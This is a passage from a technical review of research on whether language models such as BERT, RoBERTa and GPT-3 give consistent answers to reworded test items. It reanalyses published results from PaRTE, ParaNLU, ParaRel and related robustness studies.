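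The intervals in the table may be somewhat too narrow, because they treat the 1,126 items as independent when some share an original pair. Miller found that such grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The effect on PaRTE is much smaller, since most original pairs appear only once. Even if a model always changed its answers on either all or none of the items from each original pair, the standard errors would grow by about 30 percent, and the gap between the bag of words and BERT would still be significant.

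Settling the comparison between GPT-3 and BERT would take a much larger test. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, a test needs about 36,000 items per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points. With 1,126 items, it has that chance only if the true difference is at least about 3.5 points. The software paper *evalci* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard-sized test sets in language research are too small for many of the differences that papers report as significant.

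### Flips at a given accuracy

The secure gap, between the simple encoders and BERT, is also the one where accuracy differs greatly, so part of it may follow from accuracy alone. PVAP adjusts for this. With two versions per item, it can be estimated as the flip rate divided by the rate expected if a model's errors on the two versions were unrelated. These estimates use the average of a model's accuracy on original and reworded items, and Verma and colleagues do not report them:

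| Model | Flip rate if errors were unrelated | Actual flip rate | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 49.6% | 15.3% | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM | 50.0% | 16.7% | 0.33 |
| BERT | 40.0% | 9.5% | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 27.9% | 8.0% | 0.29 |
| GPT-3 | 32.0% | 10.1% | 0.32 |

Ranking the models by PVAP changes their order. RoBERTa had the fewest flips, but BERT has the lowest PVAP, and the bag of words is now level with GPT-3. The margins of error are about 0.04 for the first three models and a little over 0.05 for the other two. BERT's PVAP is somewhat lower than the rest, but chance could explain all the differences among the other four models. Comparing five models also involves ten possible pairs, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. After Holm's correction, which *evalci* applies to sets of model comparisons, at most the difference between BERT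 and the BiLSTM remains significant.

If BERT had its own accuracy but the PVAP of the bag-of-words encoder, it would have flipped on about 139 items. The bag-of-words encoder flipped on 172 and BERT on 107, so higher accuracy accounts for about half of the drop and lower PVAP for the rest. The same calculation gives about 97 flips for RoBERTa, which actually flipped on 90, so accuracy accounts for nearly all of its drop. For GPT-3 the calculation gives about 111 flips, and GPT-3 actually flipped on 114.

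RoBERTa and GPT-3 have a higher PVAP than BERT largely because there are fewer problems that they get wrong in every wording, so the higher PVAP doesn't mean that they handle wording worse. BERT was wrong on both versions of 258 items and GPT-3 on 168. GPT-3 was right on both versions of 844 items, 83 more than BERT. The number of items that each model got right in only one version was almost the same, with seven more for GPT-3.

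This supports the second conclusion better than the seven extra flips do. GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but did not clearly have fewer unstable answers, although a clear drop was possible. If GPT-3 had BERT's PVAP, it would have flipped on about 85 items. The comparison does not show that GPT-3 is more sensitive to wording than BERT, and it can't show why the number of flips did not fall.

### GPT-3 and the effect of the prompt

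BERT and GPT-3 differ in size, pretraining, reading direction and task training, so one comparison can't isolate a cause. Because GPT-3 wasn't trained on the task, its interpretation of "entail" also depended on the prompt. RTE's definition of the word is looser than the logical one, and a stricter interpretation could place different items near the border between "yes" and "no".

*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) comes closer to separating the effect of architecture from that of task training. One of its consistency tests has 248 RTE items with a reworded hypothesis. *BECEL* fine-tuned every model, including GPT-2, an earlier and smaller relative of GPT-3, and averaged the results of five training runs. GPT-2-large changed its answer on 13.9 percent of the items, BERT-large on 12.3 percent and RoBERTa-large on 9.8 percent. So a GPT-style model changed its answer slightly more often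 than BERT even when both had task training. The difference is about four items, however, and a difference in accuracy could account for some of it.

The choice of prompt is another source of variation. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, used the same 248 items to test ChatGPT and GPT-4 without solved examples, each with two prompt templates from earlier work:

| Model | First template | Second template |
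|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 12.5% | 9.7% |

ChatGPT flipped less often than GPT-4 with one template and more often with the other. Its two flip rates fall on either side of BERT's 12.3 percent, so the template determines whether ChatGPT looks more or less robust than BERT. With only 248 items, chance could have produced these differences as well. Still, changing the template moved ChatGPT's flip rate by 4 percentage points, over six times the difference between GPT-3 and BERT on PaRTE, so a result from one template is weak evidence about GPT-3 in general.

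Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that ChatGPT is much less consistent than fine-tuned models. On the RTE items, this conclusion depends on which fine-tuned models they chose. They compared ChatGPT with the large versions of Electra and T5, which changed their answers on 8.9 and 8.6 percent of the items, the two lowest rates among the large models in BECEL. ChatGPT with the first template changed its answers slightly less often than BERT or GPT-2.

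### Encoders near chance

The simple encoders scored 68 and 67 percent on MNLI but only 54 and 52 percent on the original RTE items. If "yes" and "no" are about equally common in PaRTE, the BiLSTM's accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Verma and colleagues suggest that both models' high flip rates may be linked to their poor accuracy.

A model that picked one of the two labels at random for each version would change its answer on half the items, but these two models did so on about a sixth. Their answers are fairly stable but only weakly related to the correct ones. The bag-of-words model is probably stable partly because replacing two words in a 20-word premise has little effect on the average of its word vectors.

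A model that favors one label would also change its answers less often, and PVAP does not correct for this. If the bag-of-words model answered "yes" to 80 percent of the items, two unrelated answers would differ only 32 percent of the time, not 50 percent. Relative to that rate, its inconsistency would be 0.48 instead of 0.31, and BERT's advantage over it could be larger than PVAP shows. The paper does not report how often each model answered "yes", so the size of this effect is unknown.

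Of the four trained models in PaRTE, the two with pretraining are accurate and the two without it are near chance, so either accuracy or pretraining could explain the gap in flips between the two pairs. One way to separate these explanations is to follow a single pretrained encoder as it learns the task, because its accuracy changes while its pretraining stays the same.

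## Does consistency come from pretraining or from learning the task?

Srikanth and colleagues varied pretraining and fine-tuning separately. When they gave a pretrained RoBERTa more examples of a task, it became more accurate but less consistent. When they kept the task examples the same and increased the amount of pretraining, both accuracy and consistency rose. They conclude that consistency increases dramatically with pretraining but not with fine-tuning. Their data support a weaker claim about pretraining, and their claim about fine-tuning depends on a comparison with models that had barely begun to learn the task.

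### Building ParaNLU

ParaNLU contains 1,000 problems and 7,782 human-written paraphrases. In 750 of the problems, the task is defeasible inference. In one example, the premise describes a woman throwing a ball down a bowling alley, the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, and the update is that the ball falls in the gutter first. The update makes a strike less likely, so the correct answer is "weakener". The 750 problems come in equal numbers from δ-SNLI, which describes visible scenes; δ-ATOMIC, which describes everyday events involving a "PersonX"; and δ-SOCIAL, which has rules of thumb about behavior, such as when it's okay to cancel a job interview.

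The other 250 problems, from a dataset called α-NLI, are abductive. In one, George decides to buy a TV, and it turns out just as he had hoped. The correct explanation is that George unpacked the TV at home and placed it where he wanted it, and the incorrect one is that the TV had a cracked screen.

Crowd workers reworded only the updates and the candidate explanations, leaving the rest of each problem unchanged. Three workers wrote three paraphrases each, with the whole problem in view. To encourage variety, the page showed them how much their wording overlapped with the original as they typed. A researcher then checked every paraphrase. In the TV problem, George could mount the TV on the wall but could not return it. About 86 percent of the 9,000 possible paraphrases passed. Three other people judged a sample of 100, and the four agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81.

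A good model would get most of a random sample of problems right in any wording, so Srikanth and colleagues selected problems by difficulty. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa-large model on separate examples and drew evenly from ten bands of its confidence in the correct answer. Half the problems came from a set that simple classifiers could solve and half from a set that was difficult for them. As a result, RoBERTa got only 51 to 54 percent of the selected problems right in their original wording, compared with 83 to 91 percent of the ordinary test sets.

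The corrected figures adjust for this selection. For example, if 70 percent of test items fell in the top band, each problem sampled from that band would count seven times as much as it does in the raw average.

### Accuracy and consistency of six models

Srikanth and colleagues trained four encoders on the same task examples from each source: a bag of words, a BiLSTM, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. They also trained a "unified" RoBERTa on the three defeasible sources combined. Curie, the GPT-3 model, had no task training beyond the solved examples in its prompt. These are the corrected results on δ-SNLI, with the minimum P_C and the PVAP that follow from them:

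| Model | Accuracy | P_C | Minimum P_C | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 50.1% | 0.38 |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 52.2% | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 73.9% | 0.38 |
| Unified RoBERTa | 81.5% | 88.6% | 69.8% | 0.38 |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 84.1% | 68.6% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 0.24 |

RoBERTa was both the most accurate and the most consistent model, but accuracy doesn't predict how the others rank in consistency. The BiLSTM was 8 points more accurate than the bag of words but almost 7 points less consistent. Curie performed about as well as guessing, yet it was more consistent than DeBERTa.

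The other two defeasible splits give a similar picture:

| Model | δ-ATOMIC accuracy | δ-ATOMIC P_C | δ-ATOMIC PVAP | δ-SOCIAL accuracy | δ-SOCIAL P_C | δ-SOCIAL PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.2% | 76.5% | 0.47 | 54.9% | 78.5% | 0.43 |
| BiLSTM | 61.1% | 74.8% | 0.53 | 59.7% | 72.8% | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 77.9% | 87.1% | 0.37 | 87.8% | 91.9% | 0.38 |
| Unified RoBERTa | 78.8% | 86.8% | 0.40 | 83.3% | 87.7% | 0.44 |
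| DeBERTa | 81.8% | 87.3% | 0.43 | 78.6% | 83.7% | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 50.6% | 89.6% | 0.21 | 53.0% | 90.9% | 0.18 |

The BiLSTM is always the least consistent model and the bag of words the second least. The top of the ranking varies. On δ-ATOMIC, Curie has the highest P_C, and DeBERTa is slightly ahead of RoBERTa in both accuracy and P_C.

### Perfect consistency near chance

On the abductive split, where random guessing would be 50 percent accurate, the bag of words was 52.4 percent accurate and the BiLSTM 51.6 percent. Neither had learned the task to any useful degree, but both had a P_C of 100 percent, meaning that no paraphrase changed whether they were right. RoBERTa was 81.5 percent accurate and had a P_C of 86.3 percent.

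A model can reach 100 percent consistency by always picking the explanation in the same position, or by looking only at the two observations, which ParaNLU doesn't reword. In either case the explanations don't affect the answer, so rewording them can't change it. If the two encoders saw the same test items in the same order, they can't both have picked a fixed position, because their accuracies would then have been equal or added up to 100 percent.

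Adjusting for accuracy does not help here, since both encoders have a PVAP of 0, compared with 0.45 for RoBERTa and 0.58 for DeBERTa.

A milder version of this problem probably affects Curie and the bag of words on the defeasible splits. A model that gave the same label 94 percent of the time, regardless of the problem, would match Curie's P_C of 88 percent on δ-SNLI. For the bag of words the figure is 89 percent. The paper does not report how often each model chose each label, but Curie's accuracy on the full δ-SNLI test set was only 48.9 percent, no better than chance. Its consistency is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes different wordings as equivalent, although Srikanth and colleagues call that consistency competitive with that of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on thousands of examples.

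### How much of the gain follows from accuracy?

The BiLSTM on the defeasible splits is therefore the only useful baseline without transformer pretraining. It was about 60 percent accurate on the paraphrases and 67 to 72 percent accurate on the original test sets, so it had learned something about the task. It still benefits from some general text, because it starts from GloVe vectors.

On δ-SNLI, RoBERTa's P_C is 16 points higher than the BiLSTM's. A model with RoBERTa's accuracy and the BiLSTM's PVAP would have a P_C of 86 percent, so higher accuracy accounts for about 12 of the 16 points and lower PVAP for the other 4. Accuracy accounts for 15 of 19 points on δ-SOCIAL and 7 of 12 on δ-ATOMIC. Most of the gain therefore comes from higher accuracy, and the rest from lower relative sensitivity to wording.

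RoBERTa and the bag of words both have a PVAP of 0.38 on δ-SNLI, but this doesn't mean that pretraining only raised accuracy. The bag of words may have a low PVAP because it favors one label, which can't explain RoBERTa's score, since a model that mostly gave one label could not be 85 percent accurate on a balanced task.

These estimates are imprecise. If 70 percent of test items were in the top confidence band, the 25 problems sampled from that band would carry 70 percent of the weight in RoBERTa's corrected figures. The whole sample of 250 would then be about as informative as 50 equally weighted problems, and the standard error could be as high as 2.8 points for RoBERTa's P_C, or about 0.11 for its PVAP. The difference from the BiLSTM on δ-SNLI alone, 0.38 against 0.54, could therefore be due to chance. The more convincing evidence is that a difference of similar size appears on two other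 splits with different problems.

### Is the correction fair to DeBERTa?

DeBERTa was the most accurate model on all four original test sets, but its corrected accuracy is far lower. It falls from 91.2 to 80.5 percent on δ-SNLI, and drops by 6 points on δ-ATOMIC, 13 on α-NLI and 16 on δ-SOCIAL. RoBERTa's accuracy drops by no more than 5 points on any test set.

Rewording may cause part of DeBERTa's drop. Within the selected sample, without any correction, its accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. But the correction probably adds to the drop. Srikanth and colleagues describe it as weighting by "model confidences" on the test set, which could mean the confidence of RoBERTa, the model they used to pick the problems, or of whichever model they were testing.

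Two details suggest that the weights come from the tested model's confidence rather than RoBERTa's. First, the researchers computed a confidence for Curie from the probabilities of the two labels, which they would not have needed if RoBERTa's confidence supplied all the weights. Second, on the abductive split, the corrected accuracies of the bag of words and the BiLSTM match their test accuracies to the decimal, although their uncorrected accuracies were 44.2 and 54.2 percent. Weighting by a model's own confidence always produces this match if the model gets each problem either always right or always wrong, while weighting by RoBERTa's confidence would produce it only by coincidence.

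Weighting by a model's own confidence restores a normal mix of problems for RoBERTa, whose confidence determined the sampling, but not for DeBERTa. Among the problems that DeBERTa answers with high confidence, the sample still contains too many that RoBERTa found hard, and these are likely to be harder than usual for DeBERTa too when reworded. Giving this group more weight doesn't change its composition, so the correction probably makes DeBERTa look less accurate and less consistent than it would be on ordinary problems.

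The uncorrected figures have the opposite bias. They include an unusual number of problems on which RoBERTa was undecided, where a small change in wording is most likely to change its answer. The unified RoBERTa shows how large this effect is. On the δ-SNLI test set it was one point less accurate than the RoBERTa model that picked the problems, but on the selected originals it was 15 points more accurate. PVAP can be calculated both ways:

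| Model | δ-SNLI uncorrected | δ-SNLI corrected | δ-ATOMIC uncorrected | δ-ATOMIC corrected | δ-SOCIAL uncorrected | δ-SOCIAL corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Unified RoBERTa | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| DeBERTa | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

On every split, the correction changes DeBERTa's PVAP from lower than RoBERTa's to higher. ParaNLU therefore doesn't show which model is more sensitive to wording relative to its accuracy, and DeBERTa's corrected PVAP of 0.51 is not good evidence that a stronger pretrained encoder is more fragile.

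All three pretrained encoders have a lower PVAP than the BiLSTM on all three splits, with and without the correction, though some of the margins are small. They also differ from the BiLSTM in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining alone explains the gap.

### More pretraining with the same task training

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Srikanth and colleagues used the MiniBERTas, a set of RoBERTa models from *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). These models were trained from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia articles and self-published books. Srikanth and colleagues added RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, and fine-tuned models at all five pretraining data sizes on the same task examples with the same settings.

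Accuracy and P_C both rose at every step. From 1 million to 100 million words, P_C rose quickly and PVAP kept falling. Beyond 100 million words, P_C continued to rise, but PVAP stayed nearly constant.

On such a curve, consistency rises only as much as the gain in accuracy implies. At a PVAP of 0.4, for example, a model with 65 percent accuracy has a P_C of 82 percent, and a model with 85 percent accuracy has a P_C of 90 percent. In the early part of the experiment, consistency rose by more than the gain in accuracy implies while the basic architecture and the task examples stayed fixed, so this part is better evidence for an effect of pretraining than the comparison with the BiLSTM. A further 300-fold increase in text improved consistency only as much as the gain in accuracy implies.

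The first and last steps changed other things besides the amount of text. The model pretrained on 1 million words has 45 million parameters, compared with 125 million for the others, so some of the first gain may come from model size. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* that RoBERTa-base also learned from news and web text, which the smaller collections lack.

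Zhang and colleagues tested the same models to find out what they learn at each stage. They first froze each model's vectors and trained small classifiers to read features from them, such as a word's part of speech or whether two expressions refer to the same person. Fewer than 20 million words of pretraining text were enough for 90 percent of the attainable improvement. In another test, the models had to choose the grammatical sentence in a pair. After 100 million words they were within 9 points of human accuracy, and more text added only 6 points. The models were also scored on five language-understanding tasks, including RTE. On most of them, improvement was fastest after 1 billion words and had not leveled off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models gain commonsense knowledge and other skills from the later text.

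This might explain the bend at 100 million words. A model needs to know grammar and word meanings to recognize that two wordings mean the same thing, and it may learn most of these early. Later text might then mainly help it solve problems it previously got wrong in every wording.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because solving such problems would raise PVAP. For PVAP to stay at 0.4 while accuracy rises from 65 to 85 percent, the variance between phrasings has to fall by 44 percent, just as the total variance does. So a flat PVAP curve means that the models' answers did become more stable after 100 million words.

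The main experiment by Warstadt and colleagues suggests one reason. They fine-tuned each model on sentences that two different rules could sort equally well. For instance, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They tested the model on sentences for which the two rules gave opposite answers, to find out which rule it had learned. Across 20 such tasks, models with little pretraining could represent the grammatical features but tended to rely on superficial ones, such as a particular word or the length of the sentence. Only RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on 30 billion words, relied on the grammatical rule with some regularity.

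A paraphrase often adds or removes particular words or changes a sentence's length, so a classifier that relies less on these cues should change its answers less often. This is a conjecture, because neither study tested the models on paraphrases. Preferring grammatical features would not guarantee robustness, because a paraphrase can also change the grammar, for example by turning "is adjusting" into "adjusts".

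### More task training with the same pretraining

In the other experiment, Srikanth and colleagues started from the fully pretrained RoBERTa-large and fine-tuned it on 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the examples for each defeasible source. The full sets have 28,300 examples for δ-ATOMIC, 65,300 for δ-SOCIAL and 75,200 for δ-SNLI. As the number of examples increased, accuracy rose and P_C fell.

The models trained on 5 percent of the data or less gave the same answer to every problem, so their consistency was nearly perfect. They were right about half the time, because strengtheners and weakeners are about equally common. Srikanth and colleagues attribute the later fall in consistency to models learning increasingly complex decision boundaries, which separate the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other.

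Suppose a classifier gives each update a score between 0 and 1 and answers "strengthener" whenever the score is above 0.5. Early in training, all scores might lie between 0.60 and 0.65, so rewording an update may change its score slightly but never its answer. To learn the task, the model has to spread the scores out, with weakeners below 0.5 and strengtheners above it. Most problems may end up far from 0.5, but if the phrasings of one problem score 0.47, 0.58 and 0.61, the model now gives that problem two different answers. The model may have been just as sensitive to the wording of that problem earlier, when all its scores were above 0.5.

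Nearly any model that learns to tell strengtheners from weakeners will be less consistent than one that never distinguishes them, so the fall in P_C does not show that task training makes a model worse at recognizing paraphrases. Learning this distinction also raises PVAP from 0. The fall in P_C is also limited. In the model comparison, which used all the examples and slightly different settings, RoBERTa-large had a P_C of 87 to 92 percent, well above the minimum for its accuracy.

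Models trained on fewer examples also had fewer weight updates, because Srikanth and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data at two and the batch size at 64. On δ-SNLI, the model trained on 1 percent of the examples had about 24 updates, and the model trained on all of them had about 2,350. The constant answers may therefore reflect too few updates as much as too few examples. A better test of whether task training affects consistency would equalize the number of updates and start from the point where a model's accuracy is clearly above chance. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that consistency might rise again with more task data.

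*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports a contrast that may have a similar explanation. It uses KL divergence to measure how much a model's probabilities for the answer options shift between paraphrases. KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It was below 0.15 for the smaller models with pretraining only, above 0.5 for the larger Qwen-7B base model, and above 1.0 for Dolly models, which were further trained to follow instructions. The paper interprets the higher values as greater sensitivity to paraphrase in the larger and instruction-tuned models.

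But a model that spreads its probability almost evenly can change its ranking of the options with very little divergence. If four options go from 26, 25, 25 and 24 percent to 24, 25, 25 and 26 percent, the divergence is only 0.002, even though the order has reversed. If they go from 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent to 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent, the divergence is 0.56, even though the same option stays on top. The paper's correlations fit this explanation. The average correlation of option probabilities between paraphrases was below 0.2 for every model except Qwen-7B, where it was above 0.7. So Qwen-7B's probabilities moved a lot but mostly kept their order, while those of the apparently stable models had little consistent order.

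ParaNLU's unified RoBERTa provides further evidence on the effect of extra task data, without relying on the near-constant models. For δ-ATOMIC, combining the three sources increased the number of training examples about sixfold and raised accuracy on the original test set from 82.6 to 84.5 percent. Corrected P_C barely changed, from 87.1 to 86.8 percent, while uncorrected P_C rose from 76.2 to 80.7 percent. The correction favors the RoBERTa model used to select the problems, while the uncorrected figures favor the unified model. On δ-SNLI and δ-SOCIAL, the unified model is also less consistent with the correction and more consistent without it. These results therefore don't show whether additional task training made RoBERTa more or less sensitive to wording.

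## Do other tests rank the encoders the same way?

Most of the models in PaRTE and ParaNLU were first trained on labelled examples of an inference task. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) instead tested encoders straight after pretraining, by having them complete statements of fact. Its test set, ParaRel, has 328 cloze patterns (sentences with a gap) for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or the network that first aired a show. BERT-style encoders learn by filling in hidden words, so they can complete these sentences without further training.

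Elazar and colleagues took patterns from two earlier collections, found more by searching Wikipedia, and wrote the rest. Graduate students accepted 95.5 percent of a sample as paraphrases. The facts come from T-REx, which links facts to Wikipedia abstracts. For each relation, a model could choose only among the answers that occur in the data, so a question about a birthplace always produced a place.

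Even with this help, BERT-large's answers conflicted. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. It filled the blank with Luxembourg in a third pattern, which described him as a person born in the missing place.

ParaRel's consistency score is the share of pattern pairs for which a model gives the same answer. A fact with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three patterns make three pairs. None of the three pairs for Pauw agree. For the Nissan Livina Geniss, a car, BERT-large named Nissan as the maker once and Renault twice, so one pair in three agrees. For Yahoo! Messenger, it gave the same wrong answer, Microsoft, to three different wordings, so its answers were fully consistent. Unlike P_C, the score treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

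The table gives averages over the 31 relations that have one correct answer per subject. Accuracy comes from one standard pattern per relation. The last column covers only the facts that a model got wrong in every wording.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency on facts always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 46.5% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 48.1% |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7% | 60.9% | 49.5% |
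| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 46.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 41.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 40.5% |

Whole-word masking is a version of BERT's pretraining that hides all the pieces of a word together. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer.

BERT was more accurate on these facts than RoBERTa and the largest ALBERT, as well as more consistent. Elazar and colleagues found its lead in consistency striking because the other two models were newer and had beaten it on other language tasks. The accuracy and consistency rankings are almost the same, and the larger version of each model did better on both measures. Each consistency figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points because results vary widely between relations, so the small differences between the two rankings could be due to chance.

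The last column helps to separate consistency from accuracy, because none of the agreement there comes from correct answers. RoBERTa-large trails BERT-large by 4.8 points overall but by only 1.3 points on facts that each model always got wrong. Most of BERT-large's advantage over RoBERTa-large therefore comes from facts that the models got right with at least one wording. ALBERT-xxlarge trails BERT-large by 9.0 points overall and by 7.6 points on the facts always answered wrongly, so its lower accuracy explains much less of the gap. The comparison is rough because the set of facts always answered wrongly differs between models.

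### Does Wikipedia explain BERT's lead?

Elazar and colleagues suggest that the cause is the pretraining text. Wikipedia was BERT's main source but, by their account, only a small part of the text for RoBERTa and ALBERT. The additional text might contradict facts from Wikipedia or cause a model to forget them. Since ParaRel draws its facts and some of its patterns from Wikipedia, a larger share of BERT's pretraining text would also have resembled the test sentences.

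Their own results for the MiniBERTas, RoBERTa models trained on 1 million to 1 billion words of Wikipedia and book text, partly test the Wikipedia explanation. The 1-billion-word model scored 38.0 percent on accuracy and 50.6 percent on consistency. RoBERTa-base was trained on about 30 times as much text, much of it from news and the web, but was only slightly better on both measures. The extra text therefore added little on this test, as the explanation predicts, but there is no sign that it did harm. The 1-billion-word model also scored well below BERT-base, although both were trained on Wikipedia and books. BERT-base had about three times as much of this text, so covering enough of Wikipedia may matter more than its share of the training text.

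The smaller MiniBERTas had a consistency of 37.1 percent when trained on 1 million words, 29.8 percent on 10 million and 31.5 percent on 100 million. A program that always gives the most common answer for the relation is perfectly consistent and has an accuracy of 23.1 percent, higher than any of these three models. The large gain came between 100 million and 1 billion words. On ParaNLU, the same models' P_C rose fastest before 100 million words. Learning individual facts probably takes more text than learning which phrases mean the same.

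In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and compared mBERT, a multilingual BERT trained on Wikipedia, with XLM-R, a multilingual RoBERTa trained on web pages. mBERT was more accurate on average, but both models had an average consistency of 43 percent. This supports the idea that training on Wikipedia helps with facts from Wikipedia, but not the idea that it makes answers more consistent. However, XLM-R has about five times as many parameters, which could have offset a disadvantage from its training text.

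Fierro and Søgaard also found that removing the full stop at the end of the English patterns lowered BERT's consistency from 57 to 53 percent and its accuracy from 39 to 32 percent. The drop in consistency is nearly as large as the gap between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large.

A model might also do well because the standard pattern resembles its pretraining text. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, tested this possibility with at least five equivalent patterns for each of 32 relations. With the standard patterns, BERT-large was right on 39.1 percent of facts and RoBERTa-large on 32.3 percent. BERT-large also led with the best pattern for each relation (46.7 to 41.4 percent) and with the worst (23.5 to 15.6 percent), so its higher average accuracy does not depend on the standard wording. On individual relations, however, the ranking of the four models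 tested changed with the pattern in 31 of 32 cases.

Cao and colleagues argue that such differences between models can come from overlap between the pretraining text and the test facts rather than from ability. This seems a reasonable explanation of BERT's accuracy on ParaRel. It would also explain most of BERT's lead over RoBERTa in consistency, because most of that lead comes from facts BERT could get right.

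### Accuracy on text from a new source

ParaRel includes no bag-of-words or recurrent encoders. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares both with transformers, but it tests distribution shift, where the test data come from a different source than the training data. It also includes convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to each short run of neighbouring words. The recurrent and convolutional models used published word vectors, either GloVe or word2vec, as input.

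In one experiment, the models learned to classify full-length film reviews from the website IMDb as positive or negative. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested them on SST-2, a collection of short extracts from professional reviews:

| Model | Accuracy on IMDb | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% |
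| LSTM with GloVe | 91.3% | 79.9% |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| BERT-base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| BERT-large | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.3% | 91.0% |

The LSTM with GloVe and BERT-base were almost equally accurate on IMDb, but BERT-base was nearly 8 points more accurate on SST-2. Both LSTMs beat the bag of words on IMDb but lost more of their accuracy than it did on SST-2. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the idea that pretrained transformers are more robust simply because they are more accurate. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain their robustness either, since GloVe's vectors were trained on nearly 300 times as much text as BERT. Model size made little difference, as BERT-large lost about as much accuracy as BERT-base.

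The advantage of transformers was larger on STS-B, where a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. When models trained on image captions were tested on video captions, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38 for the LSTM with word2vec and from 0.40 to 0.04 for the bag of words, but stayed at 0.94 for RoBERTa. This task is closely related to recognizing paraphrases, but it doesn't test whether a model gives the same answer to two versions of a question.

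Distribution shift is only indirect evidence about paraphrase, mainly because a new source changes the topics, length and difficulty of the items as well as their wording, and no item in one set has a counterpart in the other. On a reading task built from news articles, most models trained on the *Daily Mail* scored 4 to 7 points higher on CNN articles, apparently because the CNN questions were easier. An improvement like this doesn't measure how many answers would change if someone reworded the questions. For NLI, the task closest to PaRTE, Hendrycks and colleagues report results only for transformers, so the comparison between kinds of encoder uses other tasks.

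### Accuracy after training on wrong labels

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) tested many of the same models on SST-2 and IMDb and reached a conclusion less favourable to transformers. The researchers reversed 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the training labels and tested the models on unaltered data. They measured robustness by dividing the change in the share of wrong labels by the resulting change in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy hardly changes gets a very high score. LSTMs scored 245, bag-of-words and averaging models 136, transformers 110 and convolutional networks 87.

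The result for transformers depends heavily on which figures are used. With 30 percent of the labels reversed, the word2vec LSTM's accuracy fell from 86.3 to 82.9 percent. RoBERTa's fell from 94.3 to 69.8 percent in the figures behind the comparison of model types, but from 94.9 to 88.7 percent in a separate table of maximum accuracies. The 88.7 percent is higher than the LSTM's accuracy with correct labels. Mishra and colleagues write that transformers were the most accurate at every noise level, but in their comparison of model types, LSTMs were more accurate at 30 and 70 percent noise.

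Whichever figures are right, this experiment is even less relevant to paraphrase than tests of distribution shift are, because it doesn't change any wording. It measures how much wrong labels affect a model during training. A large network may fit many of those labels and still give the same answer to two wordings of a problem it learned correctly.

### Reworded questions about a passage

By 2019, BERT had outscored people on SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) reworded SQuAD questions and compared BERT with DrQA and BiDAF, two recurrent models without BERT's kind of pretraining.

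Gan and Ng made two test sets. For the ordinary one, they used a paraphrasing model to make small changes, such as replacing "What was happening to subscriber numbers" with "What was going on with subscriber numbers", and kept 1,062 questions that two annotators both judged equivalent to the originals. For the adversarial set, they rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear in the passage near a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. According to one passage, *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and filming for high-definition television began in 2009. Gan and Ng reworded a question about when the series began being shown in HDTV to ask since what year it has been "televised in HDTV", and a model that had answered 2009 switched to 1963.

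The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of exactly correct answers:

| Model | Ordinary set, original | Ordinary set, reworded | Adversarial set, original | Adversarial set, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 888 | 848 | 46 | 32 |
| BiDAF | 720 | 678 | 42 | 17 |
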